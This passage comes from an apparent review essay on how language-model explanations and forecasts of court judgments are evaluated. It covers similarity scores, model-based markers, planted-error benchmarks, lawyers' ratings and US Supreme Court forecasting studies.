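Malik and colleagues conclude that there is a wide gap between how a machine and a legal expert would explain a judgment. The texts do differ widely, but that doesn't make the machine's explanations bad. Hiding sentences is meant to show which ones influenced the model's prediction. If the model relied on odd phrases, a faithful explanation would consist of those phrases and look nothing like a lawyer's reasons. Making the explanation more like a lawyer's could make it less faithful.

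The comparison also lacks a random baseline, though it has an upper bound. Two extracts from the same judgment share vocabulary and many phrases, so sentences picked at random would score well above zero. Without that baseline, we can't tell how far above chance 0.44 is.

The ceiling applies only to extracts, because two lawyers who mark the same sentence produce identical text, while two who explain the same reason in their own words may share few phrases. None of the Indian studies has scored explanations that lawyers wrote in their own words, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's ROUGE-L of 0.45 or 0.53 might be close to what such an explanation would score against these references, or far below it.

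### Why the scores go wrong

The PredEx annotators were told to extract the judge's reasoning and add none of their own. A model trained on these extracts learns to copy, and copying raises every similarity score. It also raises the ratio of ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs, to ROUGE-1, which counts matching single words. For the untuned Llama-2, the ratio was 59%. After instruction tuning it was 87%, so where words matched, their neighbours usually matched too. For GPT-4o mini in *Vichara* it was only 38%, as one would expect from a model writing its own account.

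The copied explanations also had faults that barely affect the scores. Nigam and colleagues report that the tuned model often stopped mid-explanation because they had limited its output to 512 tokens, and that it sometimes repeated itself.

Even a perfect explanation gets a low ROUGE score if it is much longer than the reference. If the reference has 100 words and the model writes 400 words that include all of them, ROUGE-1 can be at most 2 × 100 / (400 + 100) = 0.40. *Vichara* has its models write five sections, covering the facts, issues, law, reasoning and conclusion, but the references often cover only the reasoning. *Vichara* cites this difference in form as the reason to rely on human ratings.

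Length also affects which lawyer a machine appears to resemble. Three of the five annotators marked the full reasoning, including the applicable law and procedural points such as the lower court's jurisdiction, while the other two often marked only the minimum. The machine's extracts seem to have been much shorter than the full versions. Against one of the fuller annotators, the machine scored 0.44 on ROUGE-L, the highest of the five, but only 0.09 on BLEU, because BLEU penalizes short texts. Against one of the brief annotators, it scored 0.41 on ROUGE-L and 0.28 on BLEU. Which of these two lawyers the machine resembled more therefore depends on the formula.

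An appeal may fail both because the claim is weak and because the lower court had no power to hear it, and a lawyer might give either reason to explain the result. The five annotators' choices varied in this way, but PredEx has only one reference explanation for each case, normally based on one student's reading, with senior review of doubtful points. A model that gives the other valid reason loses marks. Comparing the model's explanation with several lawyers' explanations and keeping the best match would help. BLEU was designed for use with several reference translations.

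Marked passages often don't show who won. In a 1961 case from the annotators' set, the court held that an illegitimate son could inherit the second half of his father's estate. One annotator assumed that the appellant was claiming the inheritance and concluded that the appeal had succeeded. In fact the appellant was contesting the inheritance, and the appeal failed. Two lawyers could mark the same sentence about inheritance, get a perfect similarity score and disagree about the outcome.

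**False citations.** Adding "under Rao v Mehta", an invented precedent, to the nine-word reference above gives a ROUGE-1 of 0.82. A real and relevant precedent of the same length would get the same score if the reference didn't mention it. In a long explanation, neither would change the score much, but an invented precedent can ruin the whole document for a lawyer. The legal expert who advised Vats and colleagues notes that fake citations from language models have already caught lawyers out.

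### A language model as marker, with a checklist

A researcher can ask another language model to mark the explanation instead of counting words. The simplest way is to ask for a mark out of 10, as the Saudi study did. In *ChJGBench*, the Chinese benchmark, Hu and colleagues argue that such marks are subjective and unstable for long judgments. They also reject BLEU and ROUGE, because a generated judgment can resemble the real one and still contain the wrong charge or omit a payment.

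To assess the reasoning, the marker, Qwen3-Plus, lists the key points in the model's judgment and in the real one. It then compares every point in one list with every point in the other and labels how well each pair matches. A fixed formula turns the labels into an F1-like score, so the marker never gives an overall grade. For statutes, a program checks whether the name and article number match exactly.

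This produces separate marks that a single similarity score would blend together. In the civil cases, the models that got the outcome right most often weren't the best at giving the court's reasons:

| Civil cases | Outcome of the claims | Reasoning | Statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.828 | 0.657 | 0.595 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.800 | 0.635 | 0.465 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.782 | 0.698 | 0.232 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.780 | 0.722 | 0.442 |
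| Grok-4 | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.397 |

DeepSeek-R1 reproduced much of the courts' reasoning while citing mostly different statutes, a fault that a lawyer would want to know about.

Hu and colleagues gave the marker 5,000 short extraction tasks with known answers, and it averaged 99.4% accuracy over three runs. They also had three legal professionals label 150 pairs of points as equivalent, partly equivalent or not equivalent, and compared the majority label with the marker's. Cohen's kappa was 0.89 for the court's orders, 0.82 for the disputed issues and 0.70 for the reasoning. The marker disagreed with the majority on 17 of the 150 pairs.

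This is much better evidence than there is for any of the similarity scores, but it has gaps. The professionals checked pairs of points that Qwen3-Plus had already extracted, so the test can't show whether it left out important reasons. The extraction test used passages with one clear answer, and listing the reasons in a long judgment is harder. The paper reports how well the marker agreed with the majority but not how well the three professionals agreed with one another, so we don't know whether 0.70 is close to the best possible.

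The standard is still the court's own reasoning. Hu and colleagues found that many of the disagreements arose when the model and the court reached similar conclusions through different but legally plausible reasoning. A marker with a checklist handles paraphrase well but, like ROUGE, can fail to credit a good reason that the court didn't use.

Markers may also favour models from their own family. Qwen3-Plus marked Qwen3-Max, a model from the same company. Qwen3-Max scored highest at identifying the disputed issues in civil cases (0.826, against 0.821 for DeepSeek-R1), but ranked fifth of nine on civil reasoning. There is no sign of strong favouritism, though a second marker from another company would be an easy check.

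### Planting errors on purpose

A test with known errors needs no reference explanation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AR-BENCH*, altered real Chinese criminal judgments and asked 14 large language models to review them. The benchmark has 8,700 annotated judgments, some altered and some left as they were, each with a single defendant. There are six kinds of planted error:

- a wrong charge that is easily confused with the right one
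- a missing charge
- a prison term outside the legal limits
- a prison term that ignores an aggravating or mitigating factor
- a fixed fine outside the legal range
- a fine outside the range that the law sets as a multiple of the sum involved

The model first predicts whether the judgment contains an error. If it does, the model classifies the type (charge, prison term or fine) and then generates a correction.

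Qwen3-Max did best at detecting errors, with a macro-F1 of 88.0 out of 100, and GPT-5.1 scored 81.1. Accuracy is less informative because the published scores imply that always giving the more common answer would be right about 80% of the time. LawLLM-7B, a small legal model, was right only 26% of the time, far less often than that, and had a macro-F1 of 25.0.

Correcting the errors was harder, with macro-F1 scores of 64.4 for Qwen3-Max and 44.7 for GPT-5.1. A model can be useful for detecting errors even if it can't determine what the judgment should have been. That may be enough for marking explanations, since a lawyer could then read only the ones the model flags.

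The results don't transfer directly to explanations of Indian appeals. A prison term above the legal maximum can be checked against a number in the statute, but there is no such number for checking whether a precedent was misread. Errors that researchers insert may also be easier to find than those judges or language models make. The benchmark contains no invented precedents, which are among the most damaging faults in a model's explanation.

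Researchers could, however, use the method to test the markers themselves. They could take a sound explanation, reverse its outcome, swap the parties or add a false citation, and measure how far each marker's score falls. ROUGE fails this test in the nine-word example above. The checklist marker in *ChJGBench* would probably pass when the outcome or a statute is wrong, because it scores each separately, but this would be easy to check by experiment.

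### Checking that the precedents exist

Citations are the easiest part of an explanation to check, because a program can look them up. *Falkor-IRAC* (2026) argues that the main Indian systems, including InLegalBERT and INLegalLlama, predict or summarise judgments without checking whether their reasoning can be traced to real precedents. It proposes a system that makes this check as it writes the explanation. IRAC stands for issue, rule, application and conclusion, the order in which law students learn to set out an argument. *Vichara*'s five sections follow a similar plan.

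Looking up a cited case in a complete database can establish with near certainty whether it exists. The lookup needs no reference explanation, and it catches invented cases, which similarity scores miss. But a real source may not support the claim, as with the paragraphs that Llama-2 cited in the sugar case. To catch that, a program has to compare the claim with the cited passage, which again requires a language model as marker, and the model can make errors. It is harder still to check whether the precedent governs the dispute or whether a later court has overruled it.

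An explanation can also pass every citation check and reach the wrong conclusion, or reach the right one without citing anything. So these checks work best as a minimum requirement, and they can't rank explanations that all pass.

### What similarity scores are still good for

The scores suit tasks in which the model must select passages from a judgment. The reference and the answer then come from the same text, so differences in wording are no longer a problem, and the overlap between the passages different lawyers select gives a sensible ceiling for the model's score. If several lawyers marked each judgment, the model would also be penalized less for choosing a good reason that one of them left out.

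Formula scores are useful for comparing versions of one system on the same cases with the same software. A sudden drop can show that an update made the model produce empty or irrelevant text, and a ROUGE-2 score close to the ROUGE-1 score is an easily computed warning that the model is copying. Nigam and colleagues were able to get expert ratings for only 50 of the 3,044 PredEx test cases, so some automatic check on the others is better than none.

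Comparisons between papers are much weaker, at least until researchers publish the software version, the BERTScore model and any length limit along with the scores. The formulas are the wrong kind of evidence for a claim that a model explains judgments as well as a lawyer. They measure resemblance to one set of marked passages, and a good lawyer writing freely might not score highly either.

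## Lawyers' ratings of explanations

A lawyer reading an explanation can notice a reversed outcome or a precedent that doesn't fit, errors that similarity scores mostly miss. In the four studies of Indian judgments below, people with legal training rated explanations written by language models.

| Study | Raters | Explanations | Scale | Average marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vats and colleagues | One senior legal expert | 10 by GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 to 10 | 7.2 |
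| Nigam and colleagues (PredEx) | One senior legal expert, also a co-author | 50 per model | 1 to 5 | Llama-2-7B 3.06, instruction-tuned 2.84, Gemini Pro 2.24 |
| *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction* | Three PhD scholars from a law school | 25 by GPT-3.5 Turbo for each of six inputs | 1 to 5 | Clarity 3.13 to 3.73, Linking 3.66 to 4.27 |
| *Vichara* | Three advocates with 7 to 8 years' practice | 25 per model | 1 to 5 | GPT-4o mini: Clarity 4.57, Linking 4.96, Usefulness 4.37 |

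GPT-4o mini, the newest of these models, received the highest ratings, but the ratings can't be compared directly across studies because each team used different raters and questions.

### What the marks measure

Vats and colleagues asked an expert to give each explanation a single overall mark from 0 (completely unsatisfactory) to 10 (perfect). Some of GPT-3.5 Turbo's explanations scored as high as 9.5. Explanations by OpenAI's text-davinci-003 of which statutes applied to a set of facts averaged only 4.27 over 13 cases.

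The PredEx scale also combines accuracy, relevance and completeness in one mark. A 3 means the explanation is partly accurate but misses critical details. A 4 means it is comparable to the reference explanation, and a 5 means it is completely accurate and "potentially superior to the expert's explanation".

The 2024 input experiment used two ratings, Clarity and Linking. Clarity measures how well the reasons are organised and whether both lawyers and laypeople could follow them. Linking measures how well the reasons lead to the outcome. *Vichara* kept both and added Usefulness, which measures how much the explanation would help a practitioner understand the reasoning and apply it in legal work.

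An explanation can score well on all of these and still get the law wrong. Usefulness comes closest to testing substance, because a 5 requires the explanation to mirror real legal reasoning. Linking is the furthest from it, because *Vichara*'s guidelines for advocates define it as the connection between the reasons and the predicted outcome, so a coherent argument for the wrong result can earn a 5. The 2024 paper links the reasons to the judgment's final outcome in one place and to the predicted decision in another, so its raters may not all have read the instruction the same way.

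### Did a model surpass the lawyers?

Nigam and colleagues write that their instruction-tuned Llama-2 "even surpasses the quality of explanations provided by legal professionals", citing a rating of 4. But on their scale a 4 means comparable, and only a 5 could mean better.

The tuned model averaged below 4 on both sets of cases. On PredEx, the expert rated 36 of its 50 explanations below comparable and gave the rest thirteen 4s and one 5. The untuned Llama-2 did about as well, with twelve 4s and three 5s.

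The best evidence for the claim comes from the 54 cases that the five annotators had also explained. These are the cases on which the paper's counts of each mark contradict its averages:

| Mark | Llama-2, untuned | Llama-2, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 22 | 16 |
| 4 | 21 | 24 |
| 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Average worked out from these counts | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| Average printed in the paper | 3.65 | 3.30 |

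If the counts are right, 33 of the tuned model's 54 explanations were at least comparable to the reference, including nine that were possibly better. If the printed averages are right instead, those marks belong to the untuned model and the claim loses its best support. Even if the counts are right, 45 of the 54 explanations were not rated possibly better, the only rating that allows for a model beating a lawyer. Nigam and colleagues also list as a limitation that the models still struggled after tuning to match the depth and specificity of human legal reasoning.

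The rater was also not independent, having mentored the students who marked the reference passages, advised on the rating scale and co-written the paper. The low marks on PredEx suggest that this led to little favouritism, but with only one rater, there is no way to check how another lawyer would have marked the same texts.

The paper's results also list GPT-3.5 Turbo with a rating of 3.6 on the annotators' cases. That number is the 7.2 from Vats and colleagues, cut in half. It comes from ten other cases, and halving is the wrong conversion, because half of a 0-to-10 scale runs from 0 to 5 and the PredEx scale starts at 1. Stretching the mark properly gives

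1 + 4 × 7.2 / 10 = 3.88

which would put GPT-3.5 Turbo above both versions of Llama-2 instead of between them. With ten cases and possibly a different expert, the ranking means little either way.

### Checking the marks one by one

*Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction* has an appendix with every mark from every rater, so anyone can recalculate its averages.

| Text given to GPT-3.5 Turbo | Clarity, printed | Clarity, recalculated | Linking, printed | Linking, recalculated |
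|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 3.13 | 3.15 | 3.66 | 3.68 |
| Also statutes and precedents | 3.20 | 3.25 | 3.80 | 3.79 |
| Also the lower court's ruling | 3.33 | 3.37 | 3.87 | 3.77 |
| Also the arguments | 3.47 | 3.45 | 4.00 | 4.15 |
| Facts, step by step | 3.20 | 3.28 | 3.73 | 3.29 |
| Everything, step by step | 3.73 | 3.69 | 4.27 | 3.60 |

The reported Clarity averages roughly match the marks in the appendix, but the Linking averages for the two step-by-step prompts don't, which affects the paper's conclusion. The researchers report that the fullest text with step-by-step prompting produced the best explanations on both measures. By the appendix marks, it was best only for Clarity. For Linking, the fullest text without step-by-step prompting was best, and the fullest text with it did slightly worse than the bare facts.

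Some of the Linking marks may be Clarity marks copied by mistake. For the facts with step-by-step prompting, one rater's 25 Linking marks are identical to the same rater's 25 Clarity marks. The other two raters' marks match in 23 and 19 cases. There is no similar overlap for the facts without step-by-step prompting.

All twelve printed averages are multiples of 1/15, allowing for rounding (3.13 is 47/15, for example). Three raters marking five explanations would produce such averages, but twelve averages of 75 marks each would almost never all be multiples of 1/15. The researchers may have calculated the averages from an earlier, smaller set.

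Their agreement figures are also hard to reproduce. The paper reports an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 for Clarity and 0.70 for Linking, but applying the standard formula to the ratings in the appendix gives about 0.53 and 0.32. That formula treats a 4 and a 5 as full disagreement, so a version that gives partial credit for close ratings would produce higher figures. Some ratings were far apart, though, such as the Linking marks of 4, 5 and 1 for one explanation based on the facts alone. By the recalculated figures, the scholars agreed fairly well about whether an explanation was clear, but much less about whether its reasons supported the outcome.

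This matters for the paper's conclusion that large language models have yet to reach expert level in explaining judgments. The Linking averages, as printed, are close to "good", and the researchers had no explanations written by lawyers for comparison. The ratings support that conclusion no better than they support the opposite claim about PredEx.

### High marks for wrong predictions

In the PredEx study, models that predicted outcomes about as well as a coin toss got ratings near 3 for their explanations. On the annotators' 54 cases, the tuned model predicted 31 outcomes correctly and the untuned model 23. One of the two models got a 4 or a 5 for 33 explanations, but the study's counts of marks and its printed averages are inconsistent about which model this was. If the counts are right, it was the tuned model, and at least two of those explanations argued for the wrong outcome. If the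 averages are right, it was the untuned model, and at least ten did. Either way, the expert judged some explanations comparable to a lawyer's although they argued for the wrong outcome.

The same thing probably happened in *Vichara*. GPT-4o mini's 4.96 out of 5 for Linking is an average over 75 marks, so the advocates took off only three points in total, and at least 22 of the 25 explanations got full marks from every advocate. The software predicts about one outcome in five wrongly, so about five of the 25 explanations argued for the wrong result, unless the researchers picked cases that it had got right.

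Linking also stayed high in the versions of the software with one stage removed, for which the same advocates rated 15 explanations each. Leaving out the list of the court's findings cost almost nine points of accuracy, but Linking was still 4.10. It was 4.20 without the account of the court's ruling. (The marks for the complete system in this comparison are the same as in the main study, so they apparently come from the 25 explanations and not from a matching set of 15.)

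An expert may even overestimate a model's accuracy. The senior legal expert who advised Vats and colleagues wrote, based on ten sampled cases, that GPT-3.5 Turbo had reached a high level in accuracy and explanation. Yet every fine-tuned model in the study beat it on the 256 test cases. The model may have happened to do well on the sampled cases, or the quality of its explanations may have influenced the expert's view of its predictions.

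### No lawyer's explanation to compare

The larger weakness is that no team asked raters to score lawyers' and models' explanations together without knowing which was which. We therefore can't tell whether GPT-4o mini's 4.57 for Clarity is better or worse than a lawyer would get. Practising advocates might give a colleague's explanation 4.9, or 4.2 because busy lawyers write tersely.

The material for such a comparison existed. Law students marked passages in every PredEx case, and five annotators had explained each of the 54 cases that Nigam and colleagues used. These explanations are extracts from judgments, which a rater would easily recognise, so someone would have had to write them up as prose first. That would take perhaps a few days for a sample of 50.

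The raters also knew, or could easily have guessed, that they were marking a machine's work. The advocates in *Vichara* received the case document, the predicted outcome and the model's explanation together. Knowing the source may have raised ratings from people who expect little of a machine and are impressed by any fluent answer, and lowered ratings from sceptics who look harder for faults. The studies don't show which effect was stronger.

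### Invented facts and misapplied statutes

Vats and colleagues published examples of what they call hallucinations, meaning content that the case doesn't support. The examples come from the statute task, and most are real provisions that had nothing to do with the case. For a sexual assault case, the model listed 18 provisions, including the one on murder, but only two of the five that applied. In a customs duty dispute, the correct answers were two constitutional articles about appeals and court orders, but the model named a section of the Customs Tariff Act, apparently because the text mentioned customs and tariffs.

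In a third example, a young woman died, probably of poison, after her husband's family had harassed her for money. The model missed the provisions on dowry and dowry death and suggested attempted murder and unlawful assembly. Its reasons mostly repeated the wording of those statutes, which the prompt had supplied, instead of pointing to facts in the case. This example is more worrying for anyone who skims, because the legal language was accurate even though the offences were wrong.

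The researchers noticed that the model favoured statutes that appeared often in its examples, used statutes late in the list less effectively, and tended to include as many provisions as would fit.

Errors of fact are harder to spot without the case file. In one stabbing case, the law students wrote that the appellant had killed two people with a dagger and that they died at the scene. In the model's version, someone asks him why he is stabbing one victim, and he turns on another because she was "the root of all troubles". Vats and colleagues say the model's version contains factual inaccuracies but do not list them.

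Nigam and colleagues report that instruction tuning reduced such errors, but they give examples and no count. Tuning taught the model to copy the court's own paragraphs, which are unlikely to contain invented facts, so the model may make fewer errors without reasoning any better.

Their comments on the sugar case show another risk, that a reader who knows the law can fill in a missing step and then give the model credit for it. They credit the tuned model with stating that the workers would rank equally with secured creditors if the company went into liquidation, but the printed explanation has only the court's phrase that the workers are unsecured creditors "in the absence of a liquidation".

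Models seem to make things up more when they have to find the law themselves. *When Algorithms Meet the Bench*, an essay from Daksh, an Indian organisation that studies the courts, summarises Rahul Hemrajani's 2025 evaluation of six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, on Indian legal work. All six were weakest at legal research, where they scored well below human researchers. They frequently made up case names and relied on authorities that were irrelevant or did not exist. These models are now old. A model that explains a judgment it has just read has an easier task, because the precedents are in the text it was given.

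None of the four teams that collected ratings published how often the explanations contained invented statements, so it is unclear whether an explanation rated 4 typically contains none or two.

### Whether the stated reasons led to the prediction

Raters see only the finished text, so they can judge whether the reasons are sound but not whether the model based its prediction on them.

The prompt that Vats and colleagues wrote, and that Nigam and colleagues reused, asks for the verdict before the explanation, so the text of the explanation can't have influenced the verdict. The model may have relied on the same reasons while reading the case, but the explanation alone can't show that it did.

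In the tax assessment appeal for which Zephyr gave both verdicts, the two explanations differ only at the end. According to one, the revised assessment was valid for 1998–99, so the appeal will probably succeed. According to the other, the dispute concerns 1997–98, so the appeal will probably fail. The reasons they share can't have decided the verdict, since Zephyr gave them for both.

Vats and colleagues also tried asking GPT-3.5 Turbo for the explanation first. They got explanations in 80% of cases and describe them as logically reasoned, but only 20% of the predictions were correct. Guessing between two outcomes should be right about half the time, so something else probably went wrong. The sample may have been tiny (they don't give the number of cases), or the model may have confused the labels 0 and 1.

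*Vichara* offers slightly better evidence. Its explanations draw on a list of the court's findings, and removing that list made its predictions clearly worse, so the predictions depend on the kind of material that the explanations cite. However, the last stage receives the outcome and writes an explanation to fit it, so this result doesn't show that the particular reasons in an explanation were the ones that mattered for that case.

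A researcher could test this by changing a fact that the explanation cites. If the model's explanation is that the farmers and workers lose because they are unsecured creditors, the researcher can edit the case to make them secured creditors and see whether the prediction changes. Malik and colleagues ran a similar test on a fine-tuned model by hiding sentences. None of the four rating studies tested a large language model this way.

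The legal expert who advised Vats and colleagues argues that explanations are a safeguard, because a human supervisor can see which parts of a judgment the model relied on and catch bias or mistakes. That works only if the explanation shows what the model actually relied on. The same study found signs of bias in GPT-3.5 Turbo's predictions. On a measure of uneven performance, where higher is worse, it scored 0.75 for cases with Muslim parties and 0.44 for cases with Hindu parties. A supervisor reading plausible explanations one case at a time could not detect this difference.

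Daksh similarly argues that judges get their authority from giving reasons that the parties can understand and challenge on appeal, whereas even the designers of a language model can't reconstruct why it produced a particular output. One could reply that judges' written reasons may not fully explain their decisions either, and that a higher court reviews the reasons as written. I think that reply works for a judgment that a human judge has checked and signed, because the parties mostly need its reasons to be sound. But for a client deciding whether to trust a prediction, an explanation is useful only if it reveals what the prediction is based on.

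### Law professors choosing blind

The Stanford study *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) includes the comparison that the Indian studies lack. The team recruited 16 professors from 14 US law schools who teach contract law from the same casebook. The professors wrote questions of the kind students ask after class, and the team selected 40. Each professor then answered ten questions written by others. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 40, as did NotebookLM, a Google tool with access to the casebook.

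The professors then compared 2,918 pairs of anonymous answers, each time choosing the one they would rather give a student. When one answer came from a professor and the other from a model, they chose the model's about 75% of the time. All 16 preferred the models' answers overall, by at least 56% to 44%. The best professor's answers roughly tied with the models', while the worst professor's won only 3% of comparisons. The professors could also flag answers as harmful to learning, and they flagged 3.5% of the models' answers and 12% of the professors'.

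The conditions favoured the models somewhat. Professors were supposed to spend no more than about three minutes writing each answer and to do no research, so the study compares the models with professors' quick answers, not their best work. Longer answers tended to win, although the team had told the models to stay within the usual length of the professors' answers. Length and style together explained only part of the models' lead. The study had 16 participants and the paper has 16 co-authors from schools other than Stanford, so the judges probably helped to write it. Blinding limits the bias this could cause, because a judge who wanted a particular result would first have had to recognise the models' answers.

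Two professors who saw the same pair often disagreed. They made the same choice about 77% of the time on policy questions and 65% to 68% of the time on the others, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Salinas and colleagues take this agreement as a sign of a shared professional standard, and it is, but the standard is fairly loose.

They also had another model, Llama-4 Maverick, rank newer models. Claude Opus 4.7 came first, and every model ranked above the professors. This is weaker evidence than the professors' own choices, though Llama-4 Maverick agreed with the majority of professors about as reliably as the most typical professor did.

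Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* slightly overstates the experiment's findings. The judges chose the answers they would want a student to read and did not grade correctness, so a clear answer with a small mistake could beat a correct but clumsy one. The harm flags catch some serious errors, but only those that a judge noticed without looking anything up.

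The study is good evidence that models from 2025 can explain contract law in a paragraph as well as most professors can when writing quickly. It suggests that the low marks for Llama-2 are out of date. It is much weaker evidence about explaining judgments, because the answers were about 90 words long and involved no case file, disputed evidence or lower court's ruling. American contract law is also much better covered in English-language text than most areas of Indian law.

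The hypotheticals come closest to judgment prediction, because they set out a few facts and ask how the law applies to them. Gemini won 74% of those comparisons, almost the same as in the other categories. But a hypothetical often has no single right answer, so a professor can prefer the better argument whichever side it takes. An appeal has a recorded decision, so an explanation that supports the losing side is wrong about the result even if it is well argued.

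## Forecasts of cases not yet decided

A forecast is made before the court rules, so the model cannot get the answer through leakage or memorisation. Waiting for rulings is slow, so many researchers run a backtest instead. They take decided cases, use a model whose training ended before the ruling, and give it only documents that existed by then. A backtest comes close to a forecast if every part of the system uses only information from before the ruling. But a model that can search the web may still find the result, and researchers who already know the results may unintentionally choose the design that fits them best.

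### Why the US Supreme Court

Most forecasting research concerns the Supreme Court of the United States. Bomboy (2026), in *The Supreme Court in Review*, counts 59 cases heard in the 2025 term, which ran from October 2025 to June 2026. The lower court's ruling, the parties' briefs and the transcript of oral argument all become public before the decision. The same nine justices normally hear every case, and forecasters learn the outcome and each justice's vote within a year.

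The Court tends to choose cases in which it suspects the lower court made a mistake. Ballotpedia counts 47 reversals and 16 affirmances in the 2024 term, a reversal rate of 74.6%, and puts the average since 2007 at 71.4%. A program that always answers "reverse" is therefore right about seven times in ten. The Texas Supreme Court, whose cases are also mostly petitions for review, reversed in 75.8% of the 64 cases it heard in 2025–26, according to Gibson Dunn's *Texas Supreme Court Statistics*.

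The rate also changes from year to year. Overley (2026), in *After Tense Terms, Hints Of High Court Harmony With Circuits*, reports that the justices found fault with the federal appeals courts less often in the 2025 term than in other recent terms. A model that tends to predict "reverse" loses part of its advantage in such a year, even if it analyses the cases as well as before.

### Statisticians, law professors and a crowd

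*Forecasting Supreme Court Decisions* (Epstein 2004) describes a contest in which two political scientists and two legal academics set out to forecast every case argued in the 2002 term before it was decided. The political scientists built a statistical model. The legal academics recruited 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers and, before oral argument, asked each of them only about cases in their own field.

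The model used six facts about each case: which appeals court it came from, the area of law, the type of petitioner (the party asking for review), the type of respondent, whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative, and whether the petitioner claimed that something was unconstitutional. It had no information about the particular law or facts in dispute, but it still predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 59% for the experts.

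The model and the experts were almost equally good at predicting individual votes, at 67% to 68%. The model predicted case outcomes more accurately, largely because it was better at predicting the votes of Justices Kennedy and O'Connor, who were at the centre of the Court and often decided who won (Ruger et al., *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project*, 2004). The experts did best on the justices at the ideological extremes.

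Letting the experts on each case vote raised their score to 66%, still well below the model's. If the Court reversed about as often in 2002 as it has since 2007, always predicting a reversal would have beaten the experts and come within a few points of the model. This resembles the Brazilian result, in which experienced judges and clerks barely beat chance when they had only the lower court's ruling.

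Daniel Martin Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman later tried to build a model that would work in any period. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (2016) covers the years 1816 to 2015. Their model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It predicted each term after training on earlier ones, and got about 70% of cases and 72% of votes right.

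Its inputs included the date of the decision, which nobody knows while the case is pending. The Court may take longer when the justices disagree, so the date carries some information about the result.

Blackman also started FantasySCOTUS, a free online game in which anyone can predict how each justice will vote. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017) analysed more than 600,000 predictions by over 7,000 players in *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions*. They tested more than 275,000 ways of combining the predictions, which differed, for example, in whose predictions counted. The best was right in 80.8% of cases, though a method chosen in advance might have done a little worse.

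The crowd's accuracy varies a good deal from term to term. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations to Brady Kelly, Back-to-Back Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS*, a post on a law professors' blog, gives 81% for the 2021 term, 75% for 2022 and 83% for 2023. The blog's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025) gives 76% for 2024, or 42 of 55 cases. A model that beats the crowd in one term may do so only because the crowd was less accurate that term.

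The 2024 winner, Kirill Muzyka, was a master's student in political science with no legal training. Muzyka's published score was 4,840 out of a possible 4,950 points. At ten points a vote, that would mean 484 correct votes out of 495, or 98%. Blackman wrote in 2026 that the best players get up to 85% of cases right, so the published score may contain a misprint.

### A model trained on the justices

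*The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) makes the strongest claim that a model outperforms people. Stiglitz trained Llama 3.1 70B, a large language model with freely available weights, on past cases with known results, as researchers do with the smaller legal models. The result, which Stiglitz calls the Experience Model, outputs the probability that a given justice will vote to reverse in a given case.

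Software turns the lower court's decision, the briefs and the transcript of oral argument into a structured summary of what is legally at stake, how often each justice questioned each side, and whether the questions were friendly or hostile. A simulation then draws nine votes at random according to the predicted probabilities, repeats this 10,000 times, and counts how often a majority votes to reverse. The simulation allows for the justices' tendency to vote together.

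Stiglitz enforced the cutoff by training on the 2010 to 2023 terms and holding back the whole 2024 term for testing. A random split would have put cases from the same term in both the training and test sets, so the model could have learned the Court's leanings that term. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, before the 2024 term began, so it can't have memorised that term's decisions. Stiglitz also left out decision dates and any commentary on the cases.

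Stiglitz used other, more advanced language models to extract the summaries from the documents, and the paper's account of the data doesn't name them. If their training included the 2024 decisions, the summaries could contain hints of the results. This probably didn't happen on any scale, because such hints should also have helped a version of the model without the oral argument data, and that version did worse than always answering "reverse".

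The results for the 2024 term are below. The numbers of cases are worked out from the published percentages.

| Forecaster | Cases right | Share of cases | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience Model | 46 of 56 | 82% | 74% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 42 of 55 | 76% | 81% |
| Katz and colleagues' random forest, re-run without information from after the argument | 41 of 56 | 73% | 68% |
| Always "reverse" | 41 of 56 | 73% | 65% |
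| Experience Model without oral argument | 40 of 56 | 71% | 70% |

The model's apparent four-case lead over the crowd comes from comparing two slightly different sets of cases. Stiglitz also breaks the results down by how the justices split, and over the 54 cases in that breakdown the model got 44 right and the crowd 42. Even that lead is doubtful, because the breakdown allows for only three model errors among the 23 unanimous cases, while the text lists five unanimous affirmances that the model got wrong. If all five belong in the breakdown, the lead disappears.

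With 56 cases, the 95% interval for the model's accuracy runs from about 70% to 90%, which includes both the crowd's score and the score for always answering "reverse". Stiglitz advises caution about the small number of cases, but the paper's introduction describes the model as "surpassing human performance at the case level".

The crowd's accuracy on votes was seven percentage points higher, a difference of about 35 votes out of 500. Votes in the same case tend to go together, so this is weaker evidence than 500 independent votes would give, but it is less likely to be due to chance than a gap of two cases. A forecaster can be better at predicting votes and worse at predicting winners. In a 5–4 case, a forecaster who gets eight of the nine votes right will still name the wrong winner if the one mistake is a justice in the majority.

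The crowd had an advantage because players can read the press and change their predictions until just before the ruling, whereas the model had to make its predictions at the end of oral argument. On the other hand, Stiglitz built the model after the term's results were known. Stiglitz has since been posting predictions for the 2025 term on a public research log before the cases are decided, and those are a better test.

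The Court affirmed in 15 of the 56 cases, and the model correctly predicted seven of them. When the signals in a case are weak, it predicts the more common outcome. This is a sensible way to maximise accuracy, but it is of little use to the party that won in the lower court, which mostly wants to know whether its case is an exception.

Some of the errors come from relying too heavily on the justices' politics. In *Thompson v. United States*, the question was whether a statute against false statements to a bank regulator also covers statements that are misleading but true. The model predicted that Justices Alito and Thomas would vote to uphold the conviction, probably because they seldom side with criminal defendants. They voted to reverse it, perhaps because they read statutes closely and the statute uses the word "false".

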